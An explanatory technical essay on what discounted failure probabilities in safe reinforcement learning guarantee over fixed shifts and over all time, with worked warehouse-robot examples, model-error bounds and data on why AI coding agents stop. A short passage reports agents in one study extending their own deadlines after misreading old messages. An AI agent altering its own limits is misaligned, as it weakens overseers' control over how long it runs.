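For a fixed number of steps, a limit on discounted cost can prove less than it seems to. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the chance of failing at any step from 0 to a horizon H to be at most p. (They write T and δ for these.) They charge the robot 1 − p/(H+1) for each unsafe step, credit it with p/(H+1) for each safe one, and require the expected discounted total not to exceed zero. Without discounting, this guarantees what they want. With discounting, the chance of failure can exceed p by up to

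p × H(1−γ) / (2γ^H).

They describe the excess as being of order pH(1−γ). This is fair only while H(1−γ) is small, because beyond that the γ^H in the denominator makes the excess grow much faster. The middle column below uses a slightly tighter limit from their proof, with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The last column follows from reading the same constraint as a count of unsafe steps in a run that stops at random.

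| Horizon H | Limit on failing within H steps | Limit on failing before a random stop or step H, whichever is first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| 500 | none | 0.010 |

A robot that is certain to have a one-step collision at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.0066. This is below the 0.0099 that the credits allow, so the robot passes a test meant to keep its chance of collision at 5%. The result in the last row is therefore not just an artifact of the proof.

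Mestres and colleagues also explain how to correct this, by reducing the credit for safe steps until the original limit holds exactly. For H = 500 in this example, the credit has to be about 30 times smaller. They discount because it worked better in their experiments, which included whole-body motions on a humanoid robot and collision-free flight by a small drone. They acknowledge that their implementation doesn't meet every assumption of the theory.

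### Rules that expire

In a fourth family of methods, the requirement is a rule written in linear temporal logic, a formal language that describes sequences of states using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always not failed" expresses safety, and "not failed until docked" expresses a safe arrival. Such a rule is either true or false of an infinite path.

Discounting can enter a rule in two ways. Discounted logics, including those of de Alfaro and colleagues, give a rule a value between 0 and 1 that falls with delay. Littman and colleagues instead keep the rule either true or false and give each operator a random lifetime. In their geometric linear temporal logic, "always safe" means safe for the next k steps, where k has a geometric distribution. At each step the rule fails if the robot is unsafe. Otherwise the operator expires with a fixed probability, and expiry counts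 as success. For "eventually" and "until", expiry counts as failure because the robot has run out of time.

For a single operator, the termination reading is exact by definition. The chance of satisfying "always safe" is 1 − D(γ), up to the conventions about the first and last steps. When a rule has several operators, each one expires independently. Suppose a robot is certain to collect a parcel at step 50 and deliver another at step 100, and the rule requires it to do both eventually, with γ = 0.99 for each operator. The first operator must last 50 steps and the second 100, which has probability 0.99^50 × 0.99^100, or 0.22. If the whole run had a single random end instead, the robot would complete both jobs whenever the run reached step 100, which has probability 0.37. So a rule with several operators doesn't describe a run with a single random end, even if every operator has the same γ.

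When an operator expires, either the requirement or the run could end, and what is guaranteed depends on which. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows why people want some kind of ending. It proves that for any rule that no fixed number of steps can decide, such as "never enter state q", no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of trials in an arbitrary environment, because trials can miss rare events. If an action leads to q with probability 0.00001 per step, a thousand trials have only a 1% chance of revealing it, and for any number of trials there is some probability small enough that the event is likely to go undetected.

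Yang and colleagues sort the ways around this into four groups: using only rules with a known horizon, accepting confidence intervals that may turn out to be worthless, making further assumptions about the environment, and changing the problem. They put the expiring operators of Littman and colleagues in the last group. On that view, the random ending is part of the task, so a collision after the safety rule has expired doesn't count, even if the robot is still driving around.

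The same arithmetic could go in the third group if we assume that the environment ends each run at the stated rate. Then there are no later collisions to ignore, but the assumption has to be true of the warehouse. Because the formula is the same in both cases, a paper that reports a 99% chance of satisfying an expiring safety rule should also state which case it means.

### Avoiding harm and reaching a goal

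Discounting lowers the calculated chance of reaching any set of states. If the set is a goal, the result is cautious. If the set is a collision, the result is optimistic. The docking robot shows both at once. At γ = 0.99, 63.4% of runs end before it reaches the dock at step 100, and the two kinds of guarantee treat those runs in opposite ways:

| Requirement | Runs that end early count as | Discounted probability of success | Probability if nobody stops the robot |
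|---|---|---|---|
| Never collide | successes | 0.982 | 0.95 |
| Reach the dock safely | failures | 0.348 | 0.95 |

This is why Hsu and colleagues could prove that their set is conservative, a guarantee the earlier equation lacked. A designer can't make avoidance cautious just by counting an early end as a failure. Under geometric stopping every run eventually ends, so even a robot that never collides would fail every time. A cautious rule needs some way for the robot to succeed before the run ends.

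A discounted value can still give a valid guarantee if the robot can reach a refuge where it is known to stay safe forever, like the certified region of Yun and colleagues. A robot that reaches the refuge without failing will never fail, and the discounted value can only underestimate the probability of this. A discounted value of 0.9 for safe arrival therefore proves that an uninterrupted robot stays safe with probability at least 0.9, whether or not its runs would have ended at the rate γ implies. A discounted failure value of 0.1 doesn't prove this, because discounting can also underestimate the probability of failure.

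The refuge works only if nobody interrupts the robot on its way there. If the staff cut the power at step 50 of every trip, the docking robot never reaches its dock, and even the cautious figure of 0.348 is too high. The robot's safety then depends on what it does without power in the middle of an aisle.

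## What does the guarantee say about a fixed number of steps, or about all time?

A warehouse manager usually wants to know the risk over a shift of known length or over the robot's whole working life, neither of which ends at random. A discounted guarantee limits the risk over any fixed number of steps. This limit is useful up to about 1/(1−γ) steps, but then it loosens exponentially until it reaches a probability of 1. Over all time, the guarantee puts no limit on the chance of failure unless the discounted value is exactly zero.

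### From a discount to a deadline

Suppose D(γ) ≤ δ, and the manager cares about the first H steps. A failure at or before step H has a weight of at least γ^H, and later failures can only add to the total. So

D(γ) = E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^H × P(τ ≤ H),

and dividing by γ^H gives

P(τ ≤ H) ≤ δ × γ^(−H).

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large when its average is small. It holds regardless of why the system fails or how its runs end.

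Nobody can improve on this formula knowing only δ and γ. If a system can fail only at step H, and does so with probability p, its discounted failure value is pγ^H. When that value equals δ, p is exactly δ × γ^(−H).

The stopping interpretation explains the factor. With γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.001, at most one run in a thousand fails before its random stop. If nothing failed, about 37% of runs would last to step 1,000. In the worst case, all the permitted failures happen at that step, and the risk for a robot that nobody stops is 0.001/0.368, or about 0.0027. Only one run in a thousand would last to step 6,904, so the guarantee allows every robot to fail there. After that step, the formula gives a number above 1, which is uninformative.

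At H = 1/(1−γ), the factor γ^(−H) is 2.87 for γ = 0.9, 2.73 for γ = 0.99 and 2.72 for γ = 0.999. It approaches e because (1 − 1/n)^n approaches 1/e as n grows. So the guarantee's limit grows by less than a factor of three over that many steps. Each further stretch of the same length multiplies the limit by about e again, and after five stretches the total factor is about 150.

The formula also gives the largest D(γ) allowed for a chosen risk and number of steps. To guarantee a risk below 1% over 5,000 steps at γ = 0.999, an engineer must prove that D(γ) is at most 0.000067. For 10,000 steps the limit is 0.00000045, which is probably far smaller than the error of any neural network trained to estimate D(γ).

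An earlier paper, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), replaces limits on the probability of harm with constraints that are easier to optimize. It concludes that the finite-horizon version remains safe, and establishes a "safe horizon" for the discounted version.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, use a discounted constraint to cover a fixed number of decisions. They use hospital records to train a policy for treating sepsis. They want the policy to make H decisions without leaving the patient states and treatments that the records cover, with probability above 1−β. They require the expected discounted number of departures from that region to be at most β, rather than limiting the chance of leaving it. They argue that this is enough if γ is close to 1, because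 departures after step H offset the discount on earlier ones.

That argument fails for a policy that can depart only at step H, because there are no later departures to count. At any γ below 1, such a policy can satisfy the constraint with a risk of β × γ^(−H). For β = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and 20 decisions, that risk is 0.061 instead of 0.05. The gap is small here, and a patient who drifts outside the records may well stay outside for a while, which would support the argument. But lowering the limit on discounted departures to β × γ^H would remove the gap for every policy.

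### One failure in a million steps

A system that can fail only at one late step is rather contrived. Suppose instead that the chance of failing is one in a million at every step, whatever has happened before. At γ = 0.999, a run is about a thousand times as likely to stop at the next step as to fail, so about one run in a thousand ends in failure. The exact value of D(0.999) is 0.000998, which satisfies a guarantee with δ = 0.001. Without the random stop, the chance of failing within a million steps is

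1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63,

and eventual failure is certain. At ten steps a second, a million steps take about 28 hours.

This system is close to the worst that can pass a stricter test, which requires D(γ) ≤ δ from every safe state the system can reach, as well as from the start. A robot that is certain to crash at step 6,905 fails the stricter test, because its discounted failure value is 0.999 one step before the crash.

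The stricter test gives a better limit. Write v for the discounted failure value of the current state, with v = 1 after a failure, and let w = 1 − v. In a safe state, v is γ times the average of its next values, so the average of the next w is 1 − v/γ. If v is at most δ, this average is at least r × w, where

r = (1 − δ/γ)/(1 − δ).

After H steps, the average of w is therefore at least (1−δ) × r^H. Since w is zero after a failure and never more than 1 before it, the chance of surviving H steps must be at least as large:

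P(τ ≤ H) ≤ 1 − (1−δ) × r^H.

For γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.001, r falls short of 1 by almost exactly one in a million. The guarantee now limits the risk about as tightly as a constant failure rate of one in a million would:

| Steps | Limit if D(0.999) ≤ 0.001 from the start only | Limit if it holds from every safe state reached | Actual risk at one in a million per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
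| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 6,000 | 0.405 | 0.0070 | 0.0060 |
| 10,000 | none | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | none | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 0.633 | 0.632 |

The stricter test suits sudden faults, such as a component that can break at any moment, but rarely suits failures that build up gradually. A robot sliding towards a wall passes through states that still count as safe even though a crash is already unavoidable, and no small δ can hold from those states. The warehouse robot that carries on when degraded falls between these cases. Its value at γ = 0.99 is 0.124 from normal but 0.249 from degraded, so the stricter test has to use the larger number.

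### Exactly zero, and the limit as γ approaches 1

A failure's weight γ^τ is above zero however late the failure comes, so the average weight D(γ) can be zero only if the chance of ever failing is zero. A proof that D(γ) = 0 for a single γ between 0 and 1 therefore covers all time, no matter how or when runs end. The repaired warehouse robot has such a guarantee if the repair was perfect, because it then can't get from degraded to failed.

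A positive bound on the discounted probability of a crash, however small, does not ensure safety over all time. At γ = 0.99, a robot that crashes at step 2,062 of every run still meets a bound of one in a billion.

As γ approaches 1, the weight γ^τ of each failure also approaches 1, and D(γ) rises to the probability of ever failing, as in the earlier warehouse robot example. Yun and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for their safe-arrival value in systems that don't move at random. For systems that do, the limit follows from the monotone convergence theorem, which lets us take the limit inside the average when the weights only increase.

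How fast this happens depends on how late the failures come. Since 1 − γ^τ is at most (1−γ)τ, the gap between D(γ) and the probability of ever failing is at most 1−γ times the average failure time, where runs that never fail count as zero. Here are three systems, the last of which has a 1% chance of failing at step 1 and is safe forever afterwards:

| γ | Warehouse robot that carries on | One in a million per step | 1% at step 1, then safe |
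|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.124 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.604 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.939 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.0100 |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At γ = 0.9999, the last two systems look almost the same, though one is certain to fail eventually and the other has a 99% chance of never failing. Computing D(γ) at several discount factors helps tell them apart, because the value for the system that is certain to fail keeps growing as γ approaches 1, while the other has levelled off. But levelling off doesn't prove that the value will stay level, because a fault at step ten billion would hardly show in any row of the table except the limit.

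### Staying safe forever

No list of discounted values can settle whether a system stays safe forever, so that has to be determined from the system's structure. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. This is a non-empty set of states that the system never leaves, whatever the disturbances do.

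The theorem requires the safe region to be closed and bounded, and the rule that gives the next state from the current state and disturbance to be known and continuous. The disturbances must be independent from step to step, have the same distribution each time, and come from a known set that is also closed and bounded. Every part of that set, however small, must have some chance of occurring.

The proof considers a state with the highest chance, m, of staying safe forever. The assumptions ensure that such a state exists. Its chance is the average of the chances from all its possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. None of these chances can exceed m, so they must all equal m for the average to be m, apart from exceptions with probability zero. Continuity and the assumption about disturbances rule out those exceptions. From a best state, the system can therefore move only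 to other best states, so it never becomes unsafe.

So the best chance of staying safe forever is either 1 or 0, and if it is 0, it is 0 from every state. The same reasoning works for the warehouse robot, which has only a few states. Before the repair, the normal and degraded states can both lead to failure, so no set of safe states is closed. The robot must therefore fail eventually, however small its discounted failure value. After the repair, the normal and degraded states together form a set that the robot never leaves.

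If gusts of wind have no upper limit, a drone in a bounded safe region will normally face some chance at every step of being blown out, and it will be certain to leave eventually. Engineers may prefer to model the wind as bounded, but then the proof of safety for all time depends on that assumption.

To apply their theorem, Wu and colleagues first look for a robust invariant set, using only the system's rule of motion and the range of the disturbances. They then use sampled disturbances to certify a larger set of states. From any state in this larger set, the system stays safe and reaches the invariant set within K steps with probability at least (1−ε)^K. The invariant set is a refuge, like the one in the previous section, so the system stays safe for all time with at least the same probability.

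In one example, the safe region is a disc, and at each step the system moves halfway to the centre but gets a random push. The largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the disc. With ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence in the sampling, the method certifies about 87% of the disc at various levels of safety. The certified chance of staying safe forever is 0.97 for states that need one step to reach the refuge, but only 0.63 for those that need 15. For one particular state it is 0.94, whereas an earlier method that covers only a fixed number of steps gives 0.97^K for K steps, which is below 0.05 at 100 steps.

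These figures assume that the rule of motion never changes and that disturbances never leave their range. The first assumption fails for a robot whose brakes wear out, so a guarantee about all time would not apply to it.

### Choosing a policy by its discounted value

The discount is a bigger problem when an engineer or a training algorithm uses the discounted failure value D(γ) to choose between policies than when the policy is fixed. A policy can lower D(γ) by delaying failures as well as by preventing them. At γ = 0.99, an agent can halve D(γ) by making failure half as likely or by postponing every failure by 69 steps.

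Suppose a robot has two options. Option A carries a 1% risk of a collision at step 1 and is safe forever after. Option B makes a collision at step 500 certain.

| | Option A | Option B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0066 | B |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.00999 | 0.606 | A |
| Fails within 1,000 steps | 0.01 | 1 | A |

The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.991. Just below that, an agent that minimizes D(γ) chooses the certain collision. Both options would pass a guarantee with δ = 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee would not rule out the certain collision.

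Option B is the right choice if runs end with probability 0.01 at each step, but not if the robot works shifts of 1,000 steps. In both cases, the algorithm correctly solves the problem it was given. A designer who picked γ = 0.99 only to make the equations converge quickly may not have noticed that this value also determines which option the robot takes.

Raising γ corrects the choice between A and B, but it doesn't always help. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that wants to reach a goal and has a choice of two first actions. After the first action, its chance of arriving is 0.11 at every step. After the second, it is 0.5 at the first step and 0.10 at every later one. The agent is certain to arrive eventually either way. With these numbers, the second action has the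 higher discounted value for every γ below 1, but from step 53 onwards the first action gives the higher chance of having arrived.

In the safety case, a collision replaces the goal, and the preferences reverse. An agent that minimizes D(γ) takes the first action at every γ, although from step 53 onwards the second action gives it a better chance of not having collided.

The two criteria differ because they depend on different features of the failure time. When failure is certain and γ is close to 1, D(γ) is roughly 1 − (1−γ) × the average failure time. Minimizing it therefore favours the first action, which fails after 9.1 steps on average, compared with 6 for the second. Over a long enough horizon, though, the second action is more likely to survive, because its later failure rate is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the first.

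The reversal matters little in practice in this example, since only about 0.2% of robots would survive to step 53 under either policy. A designer could reasonably prefer the policy with the longer average. But the example shows that optimizing with a discount factor arbitrarily close to 1 may still not find the policy that is best over long finite horizons.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues propose to compare policies over all sufficiently long horizons. One policy "overtakes" another if, from some step onwards, its chance of having failed is lower. They prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, one policy that always takes the same action in the same state overtakes every other policy that depends only on the current state. For safety, this is the policy with the lowest long-run failure rate. The warehouse robot's long-run rate is about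 0.0016 per step if it carries on when degraded and 0.0005 if it slows down, so slowing down is also better by this measure.

A manager who knows how many steps the shift will last can work backwards from the last step to find the policy with the lowest chance of failing within that time. This requires neither the comparison above nor a discount. But the best policy can depend heavily on the number of steps, so the manager has to know when the shift will end.

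## How close to one must the discount factor be for a real deployment?

For a robot that takes 50 steps a second and runs for a day on average, γ has to be about 0.9999998. Four safety papers from 2026 use values between 0.9 and 0.9999, which under the stopping interpretation mean average runs of between a third of a second and 17 minutes. Raising γ to the realistic value makes D(γ) slower to compute. It also makes D(γ) sensitive to model errors as small as a few parts in a billion at each step, which is a harder problem to fix.

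### From steps to seconds

The average run lasts γ/(1−γ) steps, so its length on the clock depends on how long a step takes:

| γ | Average steps | At 50 steps a second | At one step a second | At one step a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.18 seconds | 9 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 0.999 | 999 | 20 seconds | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 3.3 minutes | 2.8 hours | 6.9 days |
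| 0.99999977 | 4.3 million | 1 day | 50 days | 8.2 years |

With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average. For a software agent that acts once a minute, that is about 1.7 hours, which is plausible, so this γ may suit it. For a walking robot that acts 50 times a second, it is only 2 seconds, so its runs would end over 43,000 times a day.

To keep the meaning of γ the same at any step length, we can start from a stopping rate per unit of time, ρ (rho). If a run lasts at least t seconds with probability e^(−ρt), then it survives one step of length Δt with probability

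γ = e^(−ρΔt).

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on precise robotic manipulation, derives this formula from the single assumption that the discount for an extra delay doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. The discount for t + s seconds must then be the discount for t times the discount for s, and exponentials are the only continuous functions with this property. Geometric stopping is memoryless in the same way.

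*Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (2021) points out that γ depends on how often the controller acts, while ρ doesn't. Suppose a robot fails once every 100 seconds on average, at a constant rate, and its engineers speed up the controller from 10 to 50 steps a second. If they leave γ at 0.99, the average run shrinks from 9.9 seconds to 2, and D(γ) falls from 0.090 to 0.019. The robot now meets a guarantee with δ = 0.05 that it failed before, although it is just as dangerous. To keep the guarantee's meaning the same, they would need to raise γ to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) makes a similar correction so that a learning agent plans over the same physical time whatever its step length.

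### Discount factors in use

*CrossSafe* (2026) describes a filter that checks proposed actions for several different robots. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) uses a similar filter to steer a four-legged robot around obstacles. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train controllers for two simulated quadrotor drones and an F-16. With the discounted method that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline for their humanoid, these give:

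| Source | System | γ for safety | Steps per second | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CrossSafe* | several robots | 0.9 | 25 | 0.36 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | humanoid | 0.9, rising to 0.99 | 50 | 2 seconds at the end |
| Li, Kim and Herbert | quadrotor in 3D | 0.999 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| Li, Kim and Herbert | quadrotor in 2D | 0.999 | 60 | 17 seconds |
| Li, Kim and Herbert | F-16 | 0.999 | 20 | 50 seconds |
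| *Sensitivity Shaping* | four-legged robot | 0.9999 | 10 | 17 minutes |

All four papers use reachability methods. The stopping interpretation is exact for these methods only in special cases, so the last column shows what γ would mean in those cases.

These values don't seem to be forecasts of how long the machine will run. Li, Kim and Herbert use the same γ at three different control rates. For the corresponding setting in their method, Chen and colleagues recommend matching the average look-ahead to the time the robot usually takes to fail. That makes sense for an alarm that should sound when somebody pushes a humanoid, but a value chosen this way doesn't estimate how long the humanoid will be on its feet.

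Li, Kim and Herbert also discount rewards faster than safety, using a reward factor of 0.99 for both drones. For the 3D drone, this would mean an average run of 1 second for the task and 10 seconds for safety. A single run can't stop at two different rates, so at least one of the factors must represent something other than the chance that the run continues. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that engineers often set the higher factor for costs because meeting the safety constraint is the top priority.

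Even with a high γ, a filter may get little training data about the distant future. *Sensitivity Shaping* has the highest γ in the table, but its filter trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. If each run had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, over 99.8% of runs would last longer than that, so what the filter learns about later steps has to come from its own estimates. Rojas and Lee (2025) describe a broader mismatch in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, where they note that researchers typically evaluate agents for a finite period, whereas deployed agents may have to operate indefinitely.

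### Small errors at every step

A guarantee calculated from a model depends on how accurate the model's transition probabilities are. Let ε be the model's largest error in the one-step probability of any event. If ε = 0.0001 and the model gives a robot a 2% chance of failing at the next step, the true chance is between 1.99% and 2.01%.

Fix the policy, and imagine the real robot and the modelled one running side by side with the same random stopping time. We can match up their random moves so that, while they are in the same state, they go to different states at the next step with probability at most ε. If they stay together until the stop, either both fail or neither does. Their failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most the chance that they separate, which is at most ε for each step of the run. Since the average run has γ/(1−γ) steps,

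difference in D(γ) ≤ ε × γ/(1−γ).

The more usual proof bounds g, the largest difference over all starting states, without using the idea of stopping. The error in the next step contributes at most γε to g, and the differences after that step contribute at most γg. So g ≤ γε + γg, which rearranges to the same bound.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve on the general version of this result, which covers any reward. The older bound lets the two systems separate again at every step, when they can do so only once. For the discounted failure value, their exact worst case is

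εγ / (1 − γ(1−ε)).

A robot reaches the bound if it fails with probability ε at every step and the model predicts that it never fails. When ε is much smaller than 1−γ, the two formulas almost agree, so using the simple one makes little difference. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that engineers should improve how they train the simulator, since a tighter analysis won't help. Lobel and Parr also show that a policy chosen using the model can be worse than the best policy by up to twice the bound.

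The bound also suggests why discounting gives the stability de Alfaro and colleagues wanted: if runs are short, errors have little time to do damage.

### Two seconds or a day

Suppose an engineer wants the model's errors to change D(γ) by no more than 0.01. Here is what that takes at 50 steps a second, along with the work needed to solve the equations by repeated passes, starting from an error of 1:

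| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99999977 |
|---|---|---|
| Average run | 2 seconds | 1 day |
| Largest allowed ε | 0.0001 | 0.0000000023 |
| Passes to reach an error of one in a million | about 1,400 | about 60 million |

The number of passes needed also depends on run length. If the engineer starts with a guess of zero for every safe state, k passes account for all failures in the first k steps. They miss only later failures, which can occur only in the fraction γ^k of runs that last longer than k steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same calculation to define an agent's effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the discount's total weight.

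We can solve the warehouse robot's two equations directly at any γ, without repeated passes. For larger models, an engineer can reduce the number of passes by using longer steps. With one-minute steps, a one-day run has 1,440 steps, and about 20,000 passes are enough. The model must still count any collision that happens within the minute. Longer steps can also help learning. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) explains that with short steps, many more actions could be credited for a good outcome.

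But longer steps don't make the model's errors matter less. A one-minute step contains 3,000 of the original steps, and 3,000 errors of 0.0000000023 can add up to 0.0000069. This is also the largest error per one-minute step that keeps the total under 0.01 for a one-day run. The limit applies to the error per hour multiplied by the number of hours, whatever the length of a step.

It would be very hard to show that a model meets this limit. A common rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n. Ruling out a single unseen event with a probability of 0.0001 takes 30,000 trials, or ten minutes of data at 50 steps a second. Ruling out one with a probability of 0.0000000023 takes 1.3 billion trials, or 300 days of data. That covers only one event in one state, whereas ε has to cover every event in every state.

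The bound describes the worst case, so the real error may be much smaller. For example, after its slightly imperfect repair, the warehouse robot has a 0.0001 chance of failing at each degraded step, but this chance is zero in the model. At γ = 0.99 the bound allows an error of 0.0099, but the actual error is only about 0.0008 because the robot is rarely degraded. For one-day runs at 50 steps a second, though, the actual error is 0.975, because the robot almost always fails before the run ends and never fails in the model.

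An engineer who picks γ = 0.99 to keep the error bound small is therefore assuming two-second runs. That assumption needs evidence from how the robot's runs actually end, because the calculation can't support it. Even if the runs do last two seconds, the robot may complete about 43,600 of them in a day. To keep the day's combined error under 0.01, each run could contribute only 0.00000023, which brings the limit on ε back to 0.0000000023.

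### Discounting as a training tool

Choosing γ for convenience is defensible, because a controller trained with an unrealistic γ may still be very safe. Engineers can use the discounted value as a surrogate that is easier to optimize, as long as they then check the finished controller over the period that matters.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter to keep a humanoid robot out of areas where people might be standing. They state that discounting can move the learned safety value away from the true one, and that the filter gives no formal certificate. They tested it on 4,096 simulated trajectories per task. While walking, the robot stayed out of the protected areas in 99.95% of trajectories with the filter and 80.37% without it. When the robot was pushed at the start, the figures were 85.45% with the filter and 21.53% without it. These percentages don't depend on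 how γ is interpreted, but they apply only to periods as long as the simulated trajectories.

Yun and colleagues' safety theorem doesn't depend on the discounted value, so it holds even if γ is poorly chosen, though the robot could then be more cautious.

Separate checks matter because a surrogate can be badly wrong. When Chen and colleagues threw balls at a real humanoid robot, their discounted baseline classified as safe 72% of the states that were already unsafe or later became unsafe. They attribute this to slow learning, since each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. The discounted value alone would not have revealed these errors.

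Simulations used to check a safety estimate can also be too short for its discount factor. Li, Kim and Herbert compare their learned safety estimates with simulated flights that last only 5 to 32 seconds. At their γ of 0.999, a run has a 0.1% chance of ending at each step, so between 53% and 70% of runs would last longer than the corresponding flight.

A longer simulation would fix that and remove the error caused by an unrealistic γ, but it would not remove the error in the model. Over H steps, the simulated and real chances of failure can still differ by up to ε × H, so keeping the difference under 0.01 for a day at 50 steps a second again requires an ε of about 0.0000000023. Tests on real robots don't depend on the model. By the same rule of thumb, 300 day-long runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% per run, provided the tests resemble the deployment.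 That is as much robot time as it takes to rule out a single unseen event in the model, and a fleet of 30 robots could do it in ten days.

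## How do runs of AI agents and robots actually end?

AI agents mostly stop because they have finished, need an answer or have reached a limit, and seldom for reasons unrelated to their work. Their run lengths also don't fit a constant stopping rate. In records from 2025 and 2026, the longest stretches of work last at least six times as long as such a rate would predict from the median. These records all come from software agents, and robots with batteries and shifts may well follow a different pattern.

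### Six kinds of ending

For γ to be the chance that a run continues, the stopping rate has to be constant and unrelated to what the system is doing. Common endings differ on both counts:

| What ends the run | Chance of ending at the next step | Does it depend on the system's state? |
|---|---|---|
| A random timer or inspection | Constant by design | No, if it always ends the run |
| An unrelated interruption from outside | Roughly constant | Usually not |
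| A fixed limit on time or budget | Zero before the limit, then certain | Not for time, but often for a budget |
| Finishing the task | Changes with progress | Yes |
| Somebody stops the system because it looks wrong | Higher when there are signs of trouble | Yes |
| No planned end | Close to zero | Depends on what eventually ends it |

A random timer meets both conditions. In Littman and colleagues' expiring safety rules, for example, the timer is part of the task. A warehouse could use a random timer by having a computer take each robot off the floor with probability 0.01 at every step, regardless of the robot's state.

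Random inspections meet the conditions only if every inspection ends the run. Suppose an inspector checks the warehouse robot with probability 0.01 at each step, but removes it only if it is degraded. The robot that carries on at full speed then has a collision in 66% of its runs, compared with 12% if every inspection ended the run. The increase is partly because healthy robots stay on the floor longer, but D(0.99) is still too low by a factor of five.

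Outside interruptions act much like a random timer if they are unrelated to the work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five runs in which a coding agent had to choose a research question, carry out the study and write a paper. Twice, the agent stopped because the AI model behind it was temporarily at capacity, presumably because of demand from other customers rather than anything in the agent's research. But demand varies with the time of day. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* that requests on a large production platform for agents fell on weekday nights to 17.6% of their daytime level. If other providers see a similar pattern, capacity stops are much more likely by day.

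Fujimura's agents also reached their subscription's usage limit 12 times. An agent that does more reaches the limit sooner, so these stops aren't independent of the work. After each of the 14 stops, a second agent sent a fixed message to resume, and the same research continued. For a safety guarantee, the stops therefore count as pauses within a run.

Runs with a fixed time limit follow a different pattern. Fujimura allowed 12 hours for a first draft, not counting stops for usage limits. The five drafts took between 6.5 and 11.7 hours of active work, and two were finished with less than 20 minutes left. If runs with the same average length had ended at a constant rate, 48% would have finished within 6.4 hours and 29% would have gone past 12. But the limit alone doesn't predict how long a run lasts. In an early development run, the agent had three hours and finished in about 12 minutes.

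The agents also knew their deadlines, while the proof that discounting equals random stopping assumes they don't. In three of the five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. That did no harm here, but it shows that an agent can change its deadline as well as respond to it.

In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each machine-learning task six hours and had two agents take turns on it, with at most five experiments per session. Their mathematical model has a fixed budget of experiments and a discount factor of exactly 1, which suits a hard limit better than geometric stopping would. An agent lost its working context when its session ended, but the code, trained models and earlier results carried over to the next session, so a mistake in those files could persist too.

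### Why coding agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long agents work and why they stop. The study analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

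Users with around 10 sessions behind them interrupt 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupt about 9%. Most other turns end when Claude stops by itself. The agent's policy therefore affects most stopping times, but the stopping interpretation of the discount factor requires them to be independent of the policy.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common were:

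| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in missing context | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
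| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly all of these endings depend on how the work is going. An agent that asks for approval stops just before an action that might matter, and a user who corrects the agent has usually seen something wrong. Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

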